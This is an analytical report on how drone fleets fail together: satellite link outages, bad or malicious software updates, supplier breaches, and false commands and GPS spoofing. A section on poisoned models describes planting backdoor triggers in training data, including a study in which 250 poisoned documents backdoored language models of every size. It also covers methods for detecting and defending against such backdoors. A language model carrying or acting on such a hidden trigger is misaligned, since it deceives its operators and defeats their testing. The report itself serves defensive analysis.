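Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed the July outage on a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network", according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) reports that Nicolls also promised SpaceX would make sure it did not happen again. The August outage came 25 days later. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so it can keep working after losing many of them, but the extra satellites don't help when the software that runs the whole network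 stops.

During the July outage, Starlink was down along Ukraine's entire front, wrote Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces. The outage lasted about two and a half hours. Crews flew combat missions without a video feed, and one drone commander told Reuters that the unit had postponed several operations. The front lost Starlink again on 15 September. Notebookcheck (2025) notes that a strong geomagnetic storm was forecast for the same hours, though Starlink gave no cause. If the storm caused the outage, a second satellite company's service might have failed too.

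An outage also prevents recall. A designer whose link works 99 per cent of the time can expect 99 recalls in 100 to get through over a year, but during the outage a commander who wants to call back forty drones cannot reach any of them.

A link can also fail when a fleet sends more data than the link can carry. In April 2025 the Navy tested drone boats and flying drones together in California, and Starlink struggled with the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once. Officials wrote in a safety report that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". For example, if each boat sends 4 megabits of video a second over a shared connection that carries 40, ten boats can use it without trouble, but with twelve the picture gets worse for all of them. A trial with three boats would not reveal the problem. Swarm trials have mostly been small, so they reveal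 little about how the links would perform with hundreds of drones.

When Reuters asked about the Navy's reliance on SpaceX, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems for its broad network". The Pentagon did not answer questions about the drone test. Davies's reply is a good one if the systems fail independently. Two links that are each down 1 per cent of the time will both be down once in 10,000 tries if their faults are unrelated, but once in 100 if both run through the same satellites. The spare link also has to be on the boat and take over by itself, because nobody can send a switching order over a dead connection. In August the boats waited for almost an hour, which suggests that no spare took over. In the April tests, officials also found fault with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat,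 so equipment from three suppliers had problems in one series of tests.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thinks the Navy should accept the risk of relying on Starlink because it is cheap and available everywhere. He is probably right about boats that carry only cameras. His case is weaker for armed boats, because an outage that stops them from receiving targets also stops them from receiving a recall. Service can also be cut deliberately. SpaceX restricted service to Ukrainian drones in October 2026 at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

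### An update sent everywhere at once

The best-documented case of a bad update reaching a huge number of machines is civilian. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of intrusion. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and that computers that received it began to crash. Many restarted and crashed again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million machines. These were under 1 per cent of all machines running Windows, but they included some in hospitals and airlines.

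The faulty update was a small file of matching rules and contained no new code. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new versions of the Falcon program, after long testing. Between versions, it sends these rule files, which describe what the latest attacks look like. The difference is close to the one between software and data in a weapon.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. One type of rule could compare up to 21 values, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts anything, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value in that place. The program tried to read past the end of its list and crashed, and because Falcon runs in the innermost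 part of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the error. Its automated tests missed it because all the test rules also had a wildcard in the 21st place. The new type of rule passed a stress test, and the first few rules of that type worked in the field. A checking program then approved the new file because the program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values, so the check and the file had a common-mode failure.

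Afterwards CrowdStrike made the program compare the number of values with the number expected, and made its testers try a specific value in every field. It hired two outside firms to review the code. It now sends each new rules file to a small group first and then to successively wider groups of customers. Engineers look for crashes or false alarms during a waiting period at each step. Customers can choose when and where to accept the files.

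New recognition signatures could crash a drone fleet in the same way, because a signature for a new type of vehicle might be the first to use some neglected part of the program. A bad file reaches office computers within hours because they are usually switched on and online, but drones in crates would get it only when somebody connected them. A fault that doesn't cause a crash could also be harder to notice. If the new signature made drones mistake ambulances for trucks, they would go on flying normally.

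Recovery also takes time. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release. A drone force on a fast-moving front could lose a battle in that time.

### Do identical weapons make identical mistakes?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every identical one. A force therefore has to add up the damage that all of them could do before a human can step in. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

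The harm depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the fault. Suppose a force launches ten drones a minute and a shared fault makes them attack the wrong vehicles. The force will have launched 150 drones if the commander takes 15 minutes to realise this, but only 30 if it takes three. If the drones cannot be recalled, all of them will go on to attack.

Scharre gives a real example of identical machines failing together. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The CrowdStrike failure, eight years after Scharre's paper, was another example on a far larger scale.

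In both cases the machines stopped working, whereas mass fratricide requires weapons that keep working and choose the wrong targets. Scharre's closest evidence is the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, the operator accepted the classification, and the battery's missile killed the Tornado's crew. The next day a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the battery's radar. Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby. On 2 April an operator responded to a false missile track by bringing a battery to readiness, either unaware or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically, and the battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

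Scharre concludes that human operators kept these incidents from becoming mass fratricide, and that a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. That is plausible, but the incidents also weaken the claim that different people will reliably make different decisions. Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. Operators with the same training who see the same wrong label may well make the same mistake, so an army that relies on human confirmation should not assume that each confirmation is an independent check.

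Weapons with the same flaw fail together only if they meet its trigger at the same time. The F-22s reached the date line in formation, and CrowdStrike's rule arrived on millions of computers within a short time. The Patriot cases came one at a time over ten days, although 60 batteries were in the field, because each needed a friendly aircraft to fly past in a way that triggered the flaw. An update sent to a whole fleet at once is dangerous partly because it can itself be the trigger, and it reaches every weapon on the same day.

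A fault can also spread between different types of weapons. Schmidt and Guertin (2026) warn in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that one software update could cause a cascading failure, in which a fault in one system disrupts the next. For example, an update to a headquarters server might change the order in which it sends latitude and longitude. Drones from three manufacturers could then all fly to the wrong place, though none of their own software had changed. Schmidt and Guertin, who both used to direct the Pentagon's independent testing office, argue that the department can now send out software faster than it can test it. They cite a 2024 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that the gap is widening.

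They do not describe a case in which an update spread through a force this way. Their closest evidence comes from the Navy's Project Overmatch, where engineers sent out a new capability quickly over the air but needed much longer to confirm that it worked with other systems at scale. There is now strong evidence that identical systems can stop together, but the claim that large numbers of weapons will attack the wrong targets together is still a forecast, if a reasonable one.

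### How a staged rollout works

The main defence against a bad release is to give it to a few weapons first. If a fault shows itself in a fraction f of units, the chance that all n trial units miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that the trial reveals it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault shows in 5 per cent of units, a trial of 20 units has a 64 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a trial of 60 has a 95 per cent chance. As a rule of thumb, a force needs about 3 ÷ f trial units for a 95 per cent chance, where f is the fraction of units that show the fault. That means about 300 trial units for a fault that shows in 1 per cent of units, and about 3,000 for one that shows in 0.1 per cent.

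Suppose Auterion prepared a release for the 50,000 Shrikes in Ukraine, and it contained a fault that gave each drone a 5 per cent chance of failing. If every drone received it at once, about 2,500 would fail. If it went to 20 drones and then to another 60, on average four of those 80 would fail, and there would be a 98 per cent chance of at least one failure. Engineers could then withdraw the release, provided the drones could go back to the old version. Schmidt and Guertin recommend fielding updates in a limited "beta" form that units can quickly undo.

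The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. If crews report only half of them, the chance that the 60 trial drones reveal the fault falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Failures are harder to identify in attack drones, because a drone that misses leaves little to examine and may have missed for other reasons. Suppose jamming already makes 30 per cent of drones miss, and the new release raises the miss rate to 35 per cent. A standard statistical test that gives a false alarm one time in 20 and catches a real fault four times in five would need about 530 flights to detect the increase.

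Trial units also need to operate in the conditions the rest of the fleet will meet. Testing a thousand drones over a Florida field in June will not reveal a camera fault that appears only over snow. During a rollout, two versions are in service at the same time. In a swarm that divides targets among its drones, those running different versions may assign the targets differently, so a force should probably update all the drones in a swarm together.

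Staging limits the reach of a deliberately corrupted update as well, unless an attacker has designed it to behave until the trial is over.

### The software that arrived a day late

Holding back an update can also kill people. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery should have engaged the missile but never tracked it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

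The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. This made each tick off by about a ten-millionth of a second, and the error grew for as long as the system stayed switched on. After detecting an incoming missile, the Patriot worked out where it should appear next and looked only there. That search area was about 55 metres out of place after 8 hours and 137 metres after about 20 hours, which was enough for the Patriot to lose track of a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours, and its search area was 687 metres out of place.

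The Army knew about the problem two weeks earlier:

- On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the shift after 8 hours.
- On 16 February the office released corrected software.
- On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, and did not tell them how long that was.
- On 25 February the Scud hit the barracks.
- On 26 February the corrected software reached Dhahran.

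The delay came from arranging air and road transport in wartime. Over a modern network, the same correction could have arrived on 16 February. Dhahran is therefore strong evidence for fast updates and a challenge to Schmidt and Guertin's worry about speed. But it doesn't show that every weapon should receive every release immediately. Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock, so a short message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have prevented the failure without any new software. While a release is still being tested, a warning with a workaround can go to everyone.

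A badly planned trial would also have missed the flaw at Dhahran. Running a hundred Patriots for two hours each would not have revealed it, because the error needed a day to build up. A trial needs to run long enough as well as include enough units. The Army had limited data because American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders and found the fault.

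Even a successful update can take a weapon out of service temporarily. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and each change put a battery out of action for an hour or two. Updating the six batteries around Dhahran one at a time would have kept five working at any time.

A trial is worthwhile only if it saves more hits on average than the delay loses. As a rough example, suppose a force launches 500 drones a day and 40 per cent hit their targets. A new release would raise that to 50 per cent, so each day of delay loses 50 hits. The release also has a 1 per cent chance of grounding every drone for three days, which would lose 600 hits. The expected loss from grounding is therefore 6 hits, so a trial that caught every such fault would justify about three hours of delay. A full day would be justified only if the chance of a fleet-wide failure were above 8 per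 cent.

Those figures are invented, and they give every lost hit the same weight. The risk of a fault that sends drones into friendly troops would justify a much longer trial. So would a release shortly before an expected enemy assault, when losing the fleet for three days could lose the battle. A release that only adds a convenience can wait for weeks. Being able to undo an update quickly helps in every case because it shortens the time the fleet is grounded.

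### Two programs or one?

An armed force could run different software on different weapons. Suppose half of a 100-drone fleet runs program A and half runs program B, and each program has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that stops every drone running it. The average loss is still one drone, but the chance of losing the whole fleet falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of losing at least half of it rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, because either program can fail. A commander who needs 30 drones in the air at all times should therefore prefer two programs, but one who needs 80 should prefer a single program, because a fault in either of the two would leave only 50.

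The larger drawback is maintenance. Two programs need two sets of programmers and trial units, and engineers have to write every response to new jamming twice. If the same engineers divide their time and each program's risk doubles to 2 per cent, the average loss also doubles, although the chance of losing everything is still only 1 in 2,500. Partial failures become more frequent and updates slower. On a front where jammers change within weeks, slow updates may do more damage than rare faults.

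The gain in safety also depends on the two programs being independent. Two teams that work from the same faulty description of a friendly vehicle will both build in the error, much as CrowdStrike's rule checker repeated the mistaken count of 21 values. Both programs may rely on one satellite network. After the July 2025 outage, Brovdi called for more varied communications, and Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company OCHI gathers video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, wanted local systems that work without the internet. Adding a different radio is probably cheaper than writing a second autopilot.

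Keeping part of the fleet one release behind is a cheaper way to vary its software. It protects those drones from faults introduced in the newest version, but not from faults already in the older one. They also lack the latest fixes, which was the danger at Dhahran.

The recall function may be the best place for a second program because it can be small. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, while a separate 2,000-line program that only checks for a valid recall and makes the weapon safe would have at most one. This program would need its own receiver, so that a recall could reach it if the main link were dead, and its own keys, because an enemy could also send a false recall to the second receiver.

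## How can an attacker corrupt the updates a fleet receives?

The network that carries a faulty update to a whole fleet will carry a malicious one just as quickly. An attacker who gets a file onto the maker's update server does not need to find the drones or break into them one at a time, because the owner's system delivers the file to them. In October 2026 someone tried this against a German company that supplies drones to several armies.

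### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a company near Munich, has so far made mainly reconnaissance drones. Ukraine has flown its Vector drone for years, and Germany's armed forces fly it under the name Falke. Crews plan Vector flights with QBase, a program that runs on ground computers.

The Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* summarises a detailed account of the attack in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Intruders broke into Quantum Systems' network and put a program disguised as a QBase update on its internal servers. The fake update went out to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, but not to the drones. Someone noticed that the update was unscheduled, and the Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* credits security checks on the customers' servers with the discovery, while TecnoAndroid's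 *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* says the alarm was raised inside the company and that it is unclear how many customers installed the update.

The company has confirmed only part of this. In a statement on 12 November, it said that it had detected an attack by "hostile actors" in late October and contained it, and that its drones were safe to fly (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). CNA's *Quantum Systems says grounded German military drones flying again after cyberattack* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the grounding the next day, called it a precaution that no other customer had taken, and said the German drones were flying again. The German defence ministry did not comment on the grounding, according to Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026).

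Quantum Systems has not said publicly what the attackers were after, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum*. The claim that they used the update server comes from press reports. One person told the *Financial Times* that the company had warned customers about a malicious file sent through its QBase update server, according to Antena 3's *Startup-ul de 7 miliarde de euro care produce drone pentru Ucraina*. Two others said the grounding had kept the company out of a recent exercise. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also reported malware on an update server. The three publications may have relied on some of the same people, but their accounts agree on the main point and are consistent with the Bundeswehr's reaction.

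Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating, and Germany's military counterintelligence service, domestic intelligence agency and cybersecurity office are also involved. Russia is suspected but consistently denies being behind such incidents, according to ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack* (2026).

Malicious code can do harm without reaching an aircraft. TechRadar writes that this code might have let the affected computers receive unauthorised instructions. A planning computer holds launch sites and routes. An intruder who could read this data might learn where the crews were, and one who could change it might send a drone the wrong way without touching the drone's own software. On a reconnaissance mission, that could lead to the loss of pictures, an aircraft or the lives of its crew. An attack drone's planning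 computer would also hold the target's coordinates.

The fake update got as far as the customers' own servers, where an armed force can test a release before passing it on. That pause gave people time to notice the update, but they noticed it because of its timing. An attacker could avoid suspicion by corrupting a release that customers were already expecting. A force that takes updates every week is also less likely to be surprised by an extra one.

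### Getting in through a supplier

Armed forces tend to guard their networks better than their suppliers guard theirs. In *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces*, a study for the German foreign policy institute SWP, Paulus (2025) points out that smaller software firms and volunteer projects are often poorly protected, and that armed forces often lack a full list of the software they use. In 2019 and 2020, Russian spies got into SolarWinds, an American software company, and used one of its updates to plant malware at the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. On the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian military intelligence hijacked a satellite company's update and disrupted the Ukrainian military's communications.

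A drone that checks the maker's signature will reject a file replaced by an intruder who controls only the distribution server, because the intruder cannot sign the replacement without the maker's key. But an intruder who reaches the build server can change the program before the maker signs it. This happened at SolarWinds, whose customers received malicious code with a genuine signature. Malicious code can also receive a genuine signature if somebody tampers with a component that the maker buys or downloads from elsewhere. Paulus considers this even harder to detect because the intruder never enters the maker's systems. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the fake QBase update had a valid signature.

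An attacker can also divert customers who are trying to reach the maker's server. CubePilot, an Australian company, makes flight controllers, the small computers that keep a drone stable and on course. On 24 July 2026 an attacker took over its settings in the domain name system, which links web addresses to servers. The attacker could then intercept traffic meant for CubePilot and obtain certificates for its web addresses, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). Browsers use certificates to recognise genuine sites, so customers may have connected to the attacker's servers without any warning.

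CubePilot regained control the same day and told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it finished its checks. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker distributed altered firmware. CubePilot's products are mostly for civilian use, but the company says it also supplies guidance systems to Ukraine (Hollingworth, 2026, *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after 'security incident'*). Many manufacturers can use the same controller in their drones, so corrupted firmware could reach a force that had never dealt with CubePilot.

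### Two attacks on Russia's modified drones

Russian and Ukrainian crews both fly small camera drones made by DJI, a Chinese company that opposes military use of its products. Volunteers in Russia write replacement software that removes DJI's restrictions and makes the drones more useful at the front. Attackers have disrupted two of these software projects.

The first attack came in February 2024. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the country's military intelligence agency, claimed in *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) that it had stopped the servers behind software that Russian crews used to set up drone controllers and send video to command posts. The software also relied on those servers to tell friendly equipment from foreign. Citing "preliminary data", the agency said that once the servers stopped, the software treated everything as foreign and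 refused access. It thought that crews probably could not fly with their controllers and said they were trying to switch to manual control.

The researcher Oleg Shakirov describes a milder effect in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. He writes that the target was a volunteer effort called COS Project, whose users could not update their controllers during the attack. The attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, though they may have used other means too. Shakirov's version is safer to rely on because the intelligence agency had a motive to describe its own operation dramatically. The agency's version is still technically plausible, since a program that needs a server's permission to run will stop when the server does. A designer can avoid this by letting the drone store its permission for some days, but a captured controller would then work for just as long.

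In July 2025 attackers broke into the servers of Russian Hackers for the Front, a group that distributes firmware called "1001" for DJI drones. To keep the firmware from reaching Ukraine, the group does not let crews download it. Crews take their drones to service centres, where staff install it from laptops, known as terminals, that the group supplies. The attackers displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The group then told hundreds of service centres to stop using their terminals.

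The developers denied that anyone had altered the firmware. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that they first called the risk of malicious code "extremely low". They later checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. They had a reputation to protect, but nothing public contradicts them. The attackers also put a message on every screen, which fits the denial, because anyone who had hidden code in thousands of drones would have had good reason to keep quiet.

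By late May 2025 the group claimed to have modified 250,000 drones. Some experts doubt its figures, which nobody can verify, but Shakirov points out that they amount to only one or two drones a day for each service centre. At his estimate of 500 to 560 drones a day, each week without terminals would have delayed 3,500 to 3,900 drones. Drones that already had the firmware could keep flying. But if the firmware had been corrupted, crews could not easily have fixed their drones, because a drone with "1001" cannot go back to DJI's original software. They would have had to wait for a clean release from the developers whose servers the attackers had just entered.

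### Grounding a fleet through suspicion

There is no public evidence that any of these attackers changed the software on a drone. The Bundeswehr still stopped flying its Quantum Systems drones, and hundreds of Russian service centres were told to disconnect their terminals. An attacker can stop a fleet by giving its owner a reason to distrust the updates.

Let s be the chance that somebody has corrupted a fleet's software, H the harm that a day's flying would do if they had, and V the value of a day's flying. Grounding the fleet is worthwhile when s × H > V, or s > V ÷ H. The table uses invented values.

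| | Value of a day's flying (V) | Harm if corrupted (H) | Ground the fleet if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drones in peacetime | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Reconnaissance drones in war | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Attack drones in war | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

War makes a day's reconnaissance far more valuable. It also raises the harm from corruption, because the enemy could use stolen launch site locations to shell the crews, but in this example the harm rises less than the value. If an alarm suggests a 5 per cent chance of corruption, a peacetime force should ground its reconnaissance drones and a force at war should keep flying them. That may be why only the Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones, although the other customers have not explained their decisions. Attack drones should be grounded even in war, because corrupted ones could hit their own side or civilians. An enemy therefore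 needs to create only a little doubt to ground an armed fleet, and the grounding does the most harm when the fleet is fighting.

An attacker could exploit this by breaking in and leaving obvious traces without changing anything. The owner's best answer is to find out quickly whether anything has changed. A maker can calculate a fingerprint for every file it releases, a number that changes if even one digit of the file does. If the maker keeps the list of fingerprints out of an intruder's reach, technicians can check the software on each drone against it. They need to read the drone's memory with separate equipment, because corrupted software could report the original file's fingerprint. At five minutes a drone, checking all 50,000 Shrikes in the Ukrainian order would take about 4,200 hours, or 21 hours for 200 technicians.

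Knowing when the intruder arrived also limits the damage. CubePilot could tell its customers that firmware downloaded before 24 July was safe, so anyone who had not downloaded any since then could keep flying. An owner who cannot date the break-in has to suspect every recent release. Keeping part of the fleet one release behind also helps, because the owner can still trust those drones if the intruder arrived after their version came out.

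A force could also keep flying its drones but refuse new updates. This protects it from the next corrupted file but leaves it with old faults and outdated defences against jamming. Paulus cites a related danger from March 2025, when Ukrainian fighter jets risked becoming inoperable without American software updates. If jamming on a front changes every few weeks, an attacker who makes a force afraid to use its own update server may do more damage than one who briefly grounds its drones.

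### Poisoned models

An expert can in principle find malicious code by reading it. A recognition model is harder to inspect because it consists of millions of numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit a large collection of labelled images. An attacker who slips images into that collection, or alters the finished numbers, can add a hidden fault called a backdoor. The model then works normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image.

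Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University showed in 2017 that an attacker can plant a hidden fault in a model by tampering with its training data. They trained a model to recognise American road signs, adding images of stop signs that had a small sticker on them and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The model recognised ordinary signs about as well as one trained without those images, but it mistook more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Part of the fault survived when they retrained the model on Swedish signs. A military model with the same kind of fault might mistake any tank with a certain painted mark for a lorry.

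An attacker may need very little bad data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. These documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

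In this experiment, a large collection of clean data did not dilute the poison. The result may not carry over directly to drones, because the experiment tested language models, and producing gibberish is a cruder fault than mistaking one vehicle for another. But a drone maker's collection of labelled images is likely to be far smaller than a language model's training text, so a few hundred bad images would be a larger share of it. There is no publicly known case of a poisoned model in a weapon in service.

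Armed forces also collect much of their training data where the enemy can influence it. If a company retrains its model every month on video from the front, the enemy could corrupt an update without breaking into any system. It could park decoys where drones will film them, and if tired staff label the decoys as real tanks, the next model will learn the mistake.

A signature check does not catch a poisoned model because the fault is already in the file when the maker signs it. Each drone in the fleet correctly verifies that the file is genuine and unaltered, then installs it.

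Testing before release doesn't help much either. If the attacker keeps the trigger out of sight during a trial, no drone will show the fault, however many take part. After the release, the attacker chooses when to set off the fault, and could paint the trigger on every tank the night before an assault.

### Looking for a hidden fault

Testers could try to guess the trigger. Suppose it is a black-and-white patch of five by five pixels somewhere in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patches and 48,400 places to put them, for a total of 1.6 trillion combinations. Trying them all at 1,000 pictures a second would take about 50 years. A search can be shorter because patterns close to the trigger often work too. Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses the model's parameters to calculate, for each label, the smallest change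 that would make the model give that label to any picture. If one label needs an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor so well that nobody who only feeds inputs to the model can feasibly find one on which it differs from a clean model. For one simple type of model, inspecting its parameters doesn't help either. These proofs apply to an attacker who controls the training itself, such as a corrupt contractor. An enemy who can only slip a few images into the training data cannot build this kind of backdoor. A force therefore gains more from knowing who trained its model than from a few extra weeks of testing.

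Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland proposed a defence that guarantees some protection against poisoned images. It divides the training images into separate groups, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. With 51 groups, one poisoned image can corrupt only one model. If all 51 models agree on a picture, an attacker must corrupt at least 26 to change the result, so 25 poisoned images cannot change it. The guarantee does not extend beyond 25 images, but the real protection may be much greater. If each model needs about 250 poisoned examples, as in the language-model experiment, an attacker who cannot choose which groups the poisoned images go into would need roughly 250 × 51, or 12,750.

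This method is less accurate because each model learns from only 2 per cent of the images, and a small drone may not have the computing power to run 51 models. A manufacturer could instead run them on the ground to clean the data before training the final model. It would compare each image's label with the classifications of the 50 models that had not trained on that image. If most of them classified an image labelled as a lorry as a tank, somebody could inspect the image and ask who had supplied it.

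This works only if there is time to check the data before the model changes. The Pentagon wants swarms that can adjust their recognition settings during a mission, which would leave no release to sign or test. An enemy who showed such a swarm enough decoys might shift its settings within a single flight, and drones that shared what they had learned would spread the error. A force could still reset every drone to its last tested model after landing, so that mistakes learned in one mission do not carry over into the next.

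## How can an attacker send false commands to weapons in the field?

An attacker who cannot get into a fleet's software may still be able to give the fleet orders by spoofing, which means sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a real one. The weapons still run the program their makers tested, but they act on a false message. The number of weapons that respond depends largely on what the attacker has to start with.

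| What the attacker has | What the weapon accepts | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A transmitter | Any signal in the right form | Every receiver in radio range |
| A recording of a genuine message | The same message a second time | One weapon, or all of them if the original was a broadcast command |
| A key from a captured unit | New orders marked with that key | Every weapon that trusts the key |
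| Access to the control network | Orders from the owner's own computers | Every weapon that those computers manage |

### A stop signal that anyone could send

Polish railways have an emergency radio signal, "radio-stop", that makes trains within range brake. Over a weekend in late August 2023, unauthorized people sent it repeatedly. Radio Gdańsk reported, citing officials, that the false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions. The trains did not check who was sending the signal. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that anyone with a simple walkie-talkie could apparently do the same.

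Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Railway staff also reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios, though Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland’s train system* (2023) cites a cybersecurity website that thought the incidents were most likely a prank. Whatever the motive, the culprits stopped the trains by transmitting on the railway's own frequencies, without breaking into any system, so some analysts objected to calling the incidents a cyber-attack.

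If anyone can send a stop command to attack drones, an enemy can use it as a means of attack, and has reason to do so every day. In the inequality for judging a recall signal, an open stop command pushes q, the chance of a successful false recall, close to 1, far above 40 per cent, the highest limit in the earlier example. An open stop signal makes sense on a railway because a worker who sees a car on the track has seconds to act, a train that brakes for no reason loses only a few minutes, and few people gain anything from stopping trains.

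An attacker who has only a transmitter must get within range of each target, which limits the damage. In March 2022 an accidental failure in a shared system, Poland's electronic traffic control, affected far more trains than the false radio signals did. It put 19 control centres out of action, and the railways withdrew 457 trains and ran 1,328 late, according to *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*.

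### False positions

A false satellite navigation signal can redirect every drone that uses it, even though the signal contains no order. Russia's Shahed, a long-range attack drone, usually flies to coordinates that its crew loaded before launch, using satellite signals to work out its position.

A false signal can divert a drone by adding an error to the position its computer calculates. The drone comes down when the calculated position matches the target, so it misses by the size of the error, in the opposite direction. If the signal places the drone 5 km east of where it really is, the drone will hit a point 5 km west of the target. Its orders are unchanged, so checking who sent them would not reveal the problem.

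The attacker does not need to know the targets or how the drones communicate. Every drone that accepts the false signal picks up the same error, so a hundred drones, each with a different target, can all miss in the same direction.

Satellite navigation signals are easy to fake because nearly everyone relies on the open, unencrypted ones, according to Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London. ERR's *The Telegraph*, the Estonian broadcaster's summary of a report in the British newspaper, reports his view. Faragher says Russia also transmits dates that are wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's computer. The false date is only a number, but the result resembles that of a shutdown order.

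Ukraine's best-known spoofing system is Lima, which the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems makes and a military unit called Night Watch operates. When it is running, phones in Kyiv show their owners in Peru. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, states that Lima covers about 190 km. UNIAN's *Ракеты падают в поля*, citing Politico, reports that Cascade has delivered more than 400 units and that the armed forces have used them since July 2024.

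| Claim | Period | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare diverted about 40% of the drones attacking Kyiv | Early autumn 2026 | Serhii Beskrestnov, technology adviser to Ukraine's president |
| Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones | January to March 2026 | Cascade |
| Lima suppressed the signals of 20,500 Shaheds | 18 months to spring 2026 | Cascade |
| Electronic warfare accounted for 50 of 110 drones | 1–2 December 2024 | Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank |

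The 40 per cent figure is the most recent. *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) attributes it to a post by Beskrestnov, while HotNews.ro's *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima*, which draws on the same news agency report, attributes it to unnamed military experts. The figure combines spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the real signal without supplying a false one. The *New York Times* visited Lima's operators but could not confirm the company's numbers, according to TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors*. Ukraine will not say how many of the weapons it credits electronic warfare with stopping broke down on their own.

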